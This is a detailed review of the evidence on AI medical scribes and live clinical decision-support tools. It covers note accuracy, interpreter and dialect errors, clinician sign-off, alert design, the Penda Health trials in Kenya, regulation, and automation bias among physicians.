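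The clinicians in this study also had an advantage over most working doctors, because they wrote their notes outside a real clinic. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared AI drafts with clinicians' own notes from the same outpatient appointments and found the opposite, with the AI drafts averaging 37.06 points out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The drafts were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate. With only 18 pairs of notes, this comparison is weak evidence that AI drafts are better, but it suggests the result depends on how much time and attention the human writer has.

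Human notes contain unsupported statements too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found them in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Some of the physicians' unsupported statements may have described things they saw or already knew but never said aloud.

### Who gets the worst notes?

The quality of a note may depend on how the patient speaks. Two of the five visits in the Veterans study included accented speech, but that is too few visits to separate the effect of the accent from that of the medical problem.

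The evidence about dialect is stronger but older. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a 2020 study in which five commercial speech recognition systems made about 35 errors per hundred words for Black American speakers and 19 for white speakers. More than a fifth of the recordings of Black speakers produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% for white speakers. Those systems are now six years old and the recordings were interviews, so today's scribes may do much better with both groups. But the gap could remain even if average accuracy has improved, so a hospital would have to test for it separately.

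Interpreters are another source of error. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, wrote five scenarios in English and Spanish with 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes. Medical students acted out the scenarios, and the researchers played the recordings to two AI scribes. One scribe carried 55% of the mistakes into its notes, and the other 60%.

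In one scenario, the clinician asked whether the patient had noticed bright red blood or black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no. Both notes stated that the patient had no black stools, although the patient was never asked about them. The clinician would be unlikely to correct this at sign-off, because it matches the question they asked and the answer they heard.

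Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words were much more likely to reach the note than mistakes in interpreting the clinician's. The two scribes carried over eight and ten of the ten mistakes in the patient's words, but only three and two of the ten in the clinician's. A doctor who spoke no Spanish would also have missed the patient's original words. In two cases, one scribe recovered from the Spanish a symptom that the interpreter had left out, so a scribe that handles both languages well could eventually make these visits safer. The test was small and scripted, and newer versions of the scribes may perform differently from those tested in August 2025.

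Relatives in the room also make the software's task harder. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, 38% said errors were more common with several patients or carers present. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, which tested six products available in Canada, also found that multiple speakers affected accuracy.

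These difficulties often occur together in India. In *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026) describe crowded clinics where consultations last about two minutes, relatives speak for the patient and people switch languages mid-sentence. They found no large public collection of real Indian consultations for testing scribes. The four organisations they interviewed each relied mainly on their own data and measures, so a hospital has no independent way to compare their products.

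Other hospitals may not notice the problem in their own figures. The emergency medicine review found that doctors used scribes mostly in visits without interpreters. An average error rate from those visits would include few of the patients who need interpreters, whose notes are the hardest to get right.

### Does sign-off catch the errors?

If 31.3% of drafts contain errors, a doctor who sees twenty patients a day would receive about six flawed drafts a day (20 × 0.313 = 6.26), or about 31 in a five-day week. To sign no more than one flawed note a week, the doctor would have to correct about 97% of the flawed drafts. At the lower rate of 24.8%, the doctor would still receive about five flawed drafts a day.

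Most of these errors might do no harm. At Davis, physicians found an error with the potential for serious harm in 5.3% of the 356 drafts they checked, which would be about one a day for the same doctor. They were looking for errors in notes of their own visits, usually on the day of the visit. The estimate could still be too low, because they couldn't report that a draft had left out something they had also forgotten.

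Reading a draft takes less than a minute, but checking it properly takes longer. *For the record*, a review of the research, cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would add up to an hour and a half for twenty notes. Physicians using Nabla in the UCLA trial spent an average of less than four minutes in total on each note. Although the settings differ, a doctor who checked every draft as carefully as the clinicians in the simulation might lose the time the scribe was supposed to save.

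Doctors sign some drafts without changing a word. This happened with 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data at Davis, and with 21.1% of 494 at the medical group in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*. The doctors may have read these drafts and found nothing to fix, since the Davis physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they evaluated. The differences between doctors are more worrying, with one Davis physician changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. They may have seen different kinds of patients, but such a wide range suggests that doctors apply different standards when they sign off.

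Some of that editing is stylistic. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians told interviewers that they shortened wordy drafts and replaced everyday language with medical terms. But *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 visits and found that changes to clinical facts, such as tests, symptoms and prescriptions, were much more common than changes of style.

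Doctors also notice at least some omissions. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared the transcript, the draft and the final note for 248 emergency visits at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne. Doctors made 872 additions, and about 83% of these restored information from the transcript. An AI model judged whether each addition was in the transcript, and staff of the scribe's vendor took part in the study. The researchers did not count the omissions that remained in the signed notes.

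To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers need to know where the errors are, for example by planting them. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, found that the published evidence does not show that reviewers are good at catching errors or that they reliably review the notes. They propose training doctors on notes with planted errors, which would also produce the missing data on how many errors doctors catch. Taylor Anderson, a physician who led an earlier audit of five scribes, told the magazine Federal Practitioner that no research examines the edited note that goes into the chart.

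Other kinds of review are only a rough guide to how well doctors correct AI drafts. According to *For the record*, human review cut the share of speech recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. If doctors did equally well with AI drafts, the doctor with 31 flawed drafts a week would still sign almost four with errors in them. The real number could be higher, because a language model's mistakes tend to look less odd than speech recognition errors.

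In a vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without help found errors in only 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged things they considered acceptable. Automation bias could also grow as a product proves reliable.

Software might help check the notes, but it struggles with omissions, as people do. Fox and colleagues report that AI reviewers were good at detecting added or altered content but did little better than chance at detecting missing content. They improved when they listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of notes with a planted omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

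*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar list to add missing facts to the draft automatically. The revised drafts contained up to seven percentage points more of the information in the clinicians' own notes. Both methods need the transcript, which some tools don't keep.

For now, a practitioner with little time could concentrate on the parts of the note where Fox and colleagues found the most important errors: allergies and medication, examinations, the diagnosis and anything recorded as already done. The patient's name and sex also need checking if the software doesn't take them from the patient's record.

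### Who is responsible for a signed note?

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* states that clinicians remain fully responsible for what they sign, which includes the parts the software wrote. The cardiologists in the paper once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft note, after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment. If they had signed the note with that line in it, a later reader would have taken it as a cardiologist's recommendation.

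Regulators also rely on the clinician's review. Fox and colleagues explain that in Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation is not a medical device because a clinician reviews the summary. Australia's regulator exempts a scribe that only transcribes, but treats one that adds a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician didn't state as a medical device. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration was still asking for comments in August 2026 on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI.

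The British approach therefore depends on a check whose success rate nobody knows. It also makes practitioners responsible for mistakes by software they didn't choose and can't inspect. The practitioner's signature doesn't necessarily free the hospital or the vendor from liability. Their share would depend on local law and their contracts.

NHS England's guidance requires an organisation that adopts a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, and to keep auditing its own records. But the guidance sets no standard for calculating that rate, so a supplier could meet the requirement with a low figure from a lenient review. Hospitals should ask how the supplier counted errors, and they could plant errors in practice drafts to find out how many their staff catch.

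## Does advice given during a consultation improve decisions and outcomes?

Live advice can improve what practitioners write down and, in one simulation, which diagnoses they consider. No trial has yet shown that it makes patients healthier. The largest trial, in Kenya, was too small to detect a modest benefit, and it tested software that read typed notes instead of listening.

### When is an interruption worth it?

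Unlike an AI scribe, an assistant that gives live suggestions has to choose when to interrupt. In the knee visit, a well-timed prompt about stomach trouble could prevent an ulcer. But a prompt about something the doctor has already considered makes the doctor glance at the screen and perhaps miss the end of the patient's sentence.

Let p be the chance that a suggestion is right, B the benefit if it is right and C the cost if it is wrong. The assistant should interrupt when

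p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C). If a right suggestion does nine times as much good as a wrong one does harm, the assistant should interrupt whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right. If the two are equal, it needs more than 50%. The benefit only counts if the practitioner would otherwise have missed the point and then acts on the suggestion.

The chance of being right depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose doctors make an error worth flagging in 2% of visits. The software flags 90% of the visits that contain an error (its sensitivity) and stays quiet in 90% of those that don't (its specificity). Over 1,000 visits, that gives:

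| | Visits with an error | Visits without an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alert | 2 | 882 | 884 |

Only 18 of the 116 alerts, or about 15%, are right. The other 98 are false alarms, because there are so many sound visits that even a 10% false alarm rate among them produces more false alerts than true ones. Under the rule above, the benefit of a right alert would have to be at least 5.4 times the harm of a false one (98 ÷ 18). Catching a missed internal bleed easily meets that threshold, but catching a missing line of family history probably doesn't.

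Making the software more sensitive would hardly help, because even if it caught all 20 errors, only 17% of its alerts would be correct. With sensitivity unchanged, reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% of visits without an error would raise the share of correct alerts to 65%.

The rule treats each alert separately, but the harm from false alarms accumulates. Practitioners who see many of them start to dismiss alerts without reading them (alert fatigue), so each false alarm makes the next correct alert less useful. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, found that 10 of 14 trials of prediction and decision-support tools favoured the AI. In the trials with neutral or mixed results, the software often interrupted clinicians with alerts that required a response. One such tool found many more possible missing diagnoses than usual practice,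 but clinicians accepted few of its alerts and the quality of care did not measurably improve.

Developers can also start from how many false alarms people will tolerate. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) takes this approach with an assistant that offers hints of one to three words in everyday conversation. In its test dialogues, only about 12% of pauses called for a hint. Talukder and Haque, who wrote the paper, argue that a false alarm disturbs a conversation that was going well, while a missed hint leaves the person no worse off than without the assistant. The second point may not hold in a clinic, where a doctor who relies on the software might take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

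### Alerts on an emergency line

The closest real-life test of advice drawn from speech took place on Copenhagen's emergency phone line in 2018 and 2019. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that listened to calls and estimated, every second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or recorded it without showing it.

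Cardiac arrests made up 1,110 of the 169,049 calls the software processed, or 0.7%. The software detected 85.0% of them, and the dispatchers detected 77.5%. The software's specificity was 97.4%, far higher than in the example above, but only 17.8% of its alerts were correct because cardiac arrests were rare.

The alerts made little difference to how often or how quickly dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests. The main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests that the software had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them when they could see the alert and 90.5% when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They took an average of 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the software usually flagged the arrest about 20 seconds before they recognised it.

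One reason is that the dispatchers already recognised most of these arrests without help. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, which was impossible once the control group had reached 90.5%. Dispatchers also ignored some of the correct alerts. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That may well be worth it when someone's heart has stopped, but few prompts in a doctor's office have such high stakes.

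### How AI Consult works

The largest tests of advice in ordinary consultations are two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients there. A tool called AI Consult checks their notes in the background as they type. It doesn't listen to the conversation, so the results can show whether timely advice helps but not how well software can follow speech. Both studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

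*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed its decision support tool. The first version, in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The version from January 2025 runs automatically whenever the clinician moves on from a completed section of the record, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to open. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing but can still leave the decision unchanged.

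Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. A listening tool could face the same problem, since doctors may tell the patient the plan before the software comments on it.

Penda also had to relax the threshold for red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, because early versions showed them too often. In testing, closing one red alert could trigger a check of a half-written section, which produced another red alert. Before the team added the green tick, clinicians sometimes waited in case an alert was coming.

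### The 2025 study

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. For every 18 visits, there was one fewer visit with a diagnostic error.

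These figures imply that the raters found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits without the tool. When errors are that common, an alert is much more likely to be right than in the 2% example. But the colours were only a rough guide, as raters found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits where the final check of the diagnosis was red and 20.5% where it was green.

At first, clinicians largely ignored the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and also ran the software for clinicians who couldn't see its alerts. Both groups started at 35% to 40%. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached staff and showed clinicians with the tool how they ranked against their peers. It also fixed a fault that had delayed the alerts. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

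Treatment errors fell by 4.3% in the first month, which could be chance, and by 12.7% after the coaching began. The coaching probably contributed, but the study can't separate its effect from that of the faster software.

The result warrants caution. OpenAI funded the study and employed several of its authors. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. A clinician who asked the right question but didn't write it down could have received a worse rating than one who gave the same care and recorded it.

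Clinicians also spent longer on visits with AI Consult, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the calls.

### The randomised trial

A larger trial of the effect on patients' health began four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports this 2025 trial, which included 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The trial was cluster-randomised, with the 103 clinical officers randomised instead of the individual patients. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI had given Penda free computing credits and technical help but had no part in the design or analysis.

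The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing whether the clinician had used AI Consult.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. Although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, the estimated odds of failure after adjustment were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the tool may have had no effect.

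The adjustment accounts for which clinic and which clinical officer each patient saw. A made-up example shows how adjusting can reverse a result. Suppose a busy clinic has a failure rate of 4% without the tool and 3% with it, and a quiet clinic has 1% without it and 0.67% with it, so the tool helps in both. If 700 of every 1,000 patients in the AI group attend the busy clinic, compared with 300 in the control group, the AI group still has more failures per 1,000 patients (23, compared with 19).

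The real groups were about as uneven. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the AI group's patients and 8.6% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic saw 1.9% and 13%. This imbalance probably explains most of the reversal, although differences between individual clinicians could also contribute. The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares patients in similar circumstances. The estimated effect favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

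The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but anything from 13 fewer to one more would fit the data. The researchers had planned the study on the assumption that the tool would halve the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was a lot to expect from on-screen advice. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, co-author Bilal Mateen estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

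### Why better notes may not mean better health

The physician panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. Records from the AI group had 1.74 times the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan. But clinicians with AI Consult were no better at prescribing malaria drugs, prescribing antibiotics for fever, diagnosing high blood pressure, or referring malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these patient groups were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements.

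Part of the gain may come from how the records were worded, since AI Consult let clinicians copy its suggestions into them and the panel may sometimes have been rating the software's text. Even a well-written plan doesn't help patients if they are never told about it or can't afford it.

There is some evidence that treatment itself changed. Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, while running the model cost about 4 cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

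Better decisions can be hard to detect in patients' health. Co-author Alastair Denniston says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions get better on their own. A child with a cold will usually recover whether or not the clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic. Treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke years later, but a trial that follows patients for 14 days can't measure that.

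Patients' behaviour can also be misleading. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients may have judged their care by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

Averages can hide rare cases where the advice mattered greatly. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until she saw a yellow alert about his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Njeri finds about half of the recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong.

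### What happened after red alerts?

The panel in the randomised trial reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Advice can be safe without being needed, so these ratings don't show how many alerts identified a real error.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases. At most 195 of the 716 unjustified choices were to follow the advice fully, so at least 521 involved ignoring some or all of it. Some of those clinicians may have had good reasons they didn't write down, such as a medicine being out of stock.

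The trial may have found no clear benefit for patients partly because it added no new incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached and ranked its clinicians in the 2025 study. Another possible reason is that some clinicians in the trial's control group had used AI Consult in the earlier study and learned from it. By the end of that study, clinicians with the tool were triggering fewer red alerts in the first place. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested.

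Early in the 2025 study, a baby with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Red alerts didn't appear reliably at that stage, and Korom and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen the ones for this baby.

Pressing clinicians to follow every alert would risk having them act on bad advice. If 42 of every 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice are unsafe or inappropriate, a clinic that ranks its staff by how many alerts they resolve rewards them for following those 42 as well. A better measure would count both the good advice that clinicians ignored and the bad advice they followed, which requires physicians to review a sample of cases.

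### Can software advise by listening?

No published trial appears to have tested live suggestions based on speech in consultations with real patients. The closest study is a simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), in which 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with an AI model playing the patient. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an assistant transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider.

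After each consultation, physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. These included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between physicians and cases. The gain was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The physicians' first choice was also right more often with the assistant, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer.

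The assistant seemed to help most where physicians struggled. It raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest. This fits the interruption rule, because a suggestion adds little when the doctor already has the answer, and it can still distract them. But the researchers defined a case as hard if physicians without the assistant got it wrong. Some cases would have landed in the hardest group by chance, and their results would have improved even without the assistant, so the true difference in benefit between hard and easy cases is probably smaller.

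The simulation gave the assistant several advantages. The researchers chose difficult cases, and physicians in the comparison group couldn't look things up as they could in a real clinic. The simulated patients spoke one at a time, with no relatives in the room. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Physicians may have adopted some of the assistant's wrong suggestions, although the evidence on that was inconclusive.

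Other developers want the software to plan the conversation. *Proactive Knowledge Inquiry in Doctor-Patient Dialogue* (Pan, Liu and You, 2026) describes a prototype that keeps a running list of what the patient has said, estimates how likely each diagnosis is, and compares the information it has with the information it still needs. It then scores possible next steps, such as asking a question or recommending a test.

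A large part of the score is the expected information gain:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have either of two illnesses. A question would remove all the uncertainty if patients with one illness always answered "yes" and patients with the other always answered "no", and none if both groups answered the same way. The prototype adds points for steps that reduce risk and subtracts points for repetition and for adding to the doctor's mental load. These penalties correspond to the harm from a wrong interruption in the rule above.

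These estimates jump around during live speech because one misheard phrase can suddenly make a diagnosis look likely. The companion paper, *A Proactive EMR Assistant for Doctor-Patient Dialogue* (2026), explains that the prototype averages each new estimate with the previous one, which gets 70% to 90% of the weight. This steadies the suggestions but could slow the software's response when a patient mentions something alarming.

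So far, Pan and colleagues have tested the prototype on ten scripted conversations that two people read aloud. It picked up 48 of the 60 serious risks written into the scripts, and 15 of its 95 prompts were redundant or of little value. In a case of chest discomfort, it recommended an examination earlier than simpler systems did. The test shows that the software can follow a conversation. But because the conversations were scripted, no doctor could act on a suggestion and no patient could answer a new question, so the test can't show whether the software's questions would improve a consultation.

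*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) describes an AI system that talks to the patient itself, using live video as well as sound. The researchers compared it with primary care physicians in 120 simulated consultations. They conclude that such systems would be safest supporting a doctor and patient together, but they didn't test that arrangement.

### When does advice make the software a medical device?

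Regulators generally look at what the maker intends the software to do, so adding live suggestions to an AI scribe can change its legal status even if the microphone and the model stay the same.

Under Australia's rule for scribes, a prompt to ask about stomach trouble before recommending ibuprofen would probably count as a recommendation the clinician didn't state, which would make the software a medical device. Great Britain's exemption relies on the clinician reviewing a summary, and that reasoning doesn't easily apply to software that suggests a diagnosis nobody has mentioned.

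The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for medical purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before it goes on sale.

The United States is more permissive. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A doctor can do that at a desk, but may have only a few seconds when a suggestion appears while the patient is talking. A vendor that wants the exemption therefore has good reason to show its evidence briefly and clearly.

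According to Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the trial went ahead without a device application. An ethics committee still approved the trial, and an independent board monitored patients' safety. A hospital that turns on live suggestions through a software update may have neither safeguard.

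## How does AI advice change the practitioner's own judgement?

In experiments, physicians usually reach better answers with AI advice than without it, but they also adopt some of its mistakes and reject a lot of its good advice. They tend to feel more certain whether or not the advice was right. Most of this evidence comes from written cases. The evidence that AI erodes skills over time rests mainly on one study of colonoscopy.

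### Four ways to go wrong in the knee visit

Suppose the doctor in the knee visit uses an assistant that gives live suggestions. It mistranscribes the name of the patient's blood thinner and recommends ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in people taking blood thinners. The doctor was about to suggest paracetamol but follows the wrong advice.

The doctor could also miss something the assistant didn't mention. For example, the assistant might prompt the doctor to ask about stomach trouble but not about kidney disease, which is another reason to avoid ibuprofen. A doctor who used to ask about both might then ask only about the stomach. Like the previous error, this is a form of automation bias.

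A doctor can also settle on a suggestion too early. For example, "osteoarthritis" might appear on the screen a minute into the visit. It fits the patient's age, so the doctor stops asking how the pain began and never learns that it came on overnight with a fever, which could mean an infected joint. Doctors were prone to this error, called premature closure, long before AI.

Skill loss takes longer. After two years of prompts from the assistant, the doctor covers a shift at a clinic without one and no longer thinks to ask about the stomach.

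These problems need different remedies. If the assistant showed how uncertain it was about the blood thinner, the doctor might reject the advice on ibuprofen. But that wouldn't help with the question about kidney disease, which never appeared on the screen.

### Deliberately flawed advice

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether physicians would follow wrong AI advice even after learning how to question it. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases, but only for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

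Physicians given unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Half of the cases contained planted errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other cases, the gap on the affected cases was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants used it.

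The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Errors in half of the cases may have made some physicians suspicious, and physicians might be more likely to accept errors that are rarer.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters built trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

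Other tasks produce much smaller effects. Ekstrom cites a study of prescribing software in which wrong advice led clinicians to abandon a correct decision in about 5% of cases. None of these experiments involved a live patient, who might have said something that exposed the error.

### More confidence, right or wrong

Ong, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Success and failure of human-AI collaboration in clinical reasoning*, measured confidence as well as accuracy. They gave 30 difficult published eye cases to ten ophthalmologists, ten ophthalmology trainees and ten senior medical students. In this crossover study, every participant worked both alone and in a typed conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

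Participants' average accuracy rose from 45% alone to 60% with the AI, although the AI scored 70% by itself. A fifth of the participants did worse with help. In 58.6% of the failures, the participant accepted a wrong idea that the AI had offered.

Participants felt more confident and found the work less tiring with the AI, even when the collaboration failed. Greengrass (2026) notes in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that these failures included correct answers becoming wrong ones. Confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. A doctor who feels surer after reading a suggestion therefore can't take that as a sign that it is right.

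Less experienced people may have the same problem. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 111 first- and second-year medical students in which misleading AI explanations made the students less accurate. The students weren't reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

In the study by Ong and colleagues, the AI improved accuracy on cases that at least 47% of participants could solve alone, but not detectably on cases that fewer than 30% could solve. In the Spanish simulation of live suggestions, by contrast, the AI helped most in the hardest cases. The difference may depend on whether the AI can solve the cases that people can't. A newer model might have helped more with the hard eye cases in the Ong study.

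### A chatbot before the consultation

A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis before meeting the patient might be especially likely to settle on it too early. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in real care at two hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned 2,069 participants, mostly patients but also some relatives, to three groups. One used the chatbot, PreA, before seeing a specialist, another used it with help from staff, and the third didn't use it. PreA asked about symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The specialist read this report for about 15 seconds before the consultation.

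If specialists had copied the reports, their notes for patients who had used PreA should have differed from their other notes. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists didn't directly adopt the AI's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the reports could still have changed individual decisions. If PreA led a doctor to accept one wrong diagnosis and correct another, the notes would show no consistent pattern. The same 111 specialists also treated patients from every group, so habits they picked up from the reports could have carried over to patients who hadn't used the chatbot.

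PreA's reports seldom conflicted with the specialists' notes. Its diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of the cases compared, and no part of the report disagreed with the notes in more than 5.7% of cases. In most of the remaining cases, the specialist had written nothing to compare. There may therefore have been few cases in which wrong advice could do harm. Still, 63 of the 111 specialists named the preliminary diagnoses among PreA's most useful features.

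The average consultation also fell from 4.4 minutes to 3.1 when patients had used PreA on their own. Some of that reduction probably came from cutting unnecessary repetition, but the notes aren't enough to tell whether the specialists also stopped asking questions that would have led them to a different diagnosis.

### When practitioners ignore good advice

Rejecting correct advice can harm patients as much as accepting wrong advice, and the harm grows as AI improves. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases that required asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

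If the AI's errors and the physicians' errors were unrelated, the AI would be right and the physician wrong on 53% of the hard cases (0.83 × 0.64), and the physician would be right and the AI wrong on 6% (0.17 × 0.36). A physician who always overruled the AI would therefore lose almost nine right answers for every wrong one avoided. On the emergency cases, the ratio would be between four and five to one.

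A listening assistant would probably have a smaller advantage. In a simulated case, the AI can get everything it needs by asking, but in the knee visit only the doctor can see the patient wince. The doctor may therefore have a good reason to reject advice that otherwise looks correct.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in the same people. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 written questions. After answering each question, they saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

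In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was initially wrong and the AI was right. Physicians switched to the correct answer in 110 of these (64.3%). In another 48, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, and physicians kept their correct answer in 31 (64.6%).

The two percentages are almost the same, but the AI was right much more often than it was wrong in these 219 decisions. As a result, the physicians got 61 answers wrong by rejecting its correct advice and 17 wrong by accepting its incorrect advice. They were right 141 times, but would have been right 171 times if they had copied the AI.

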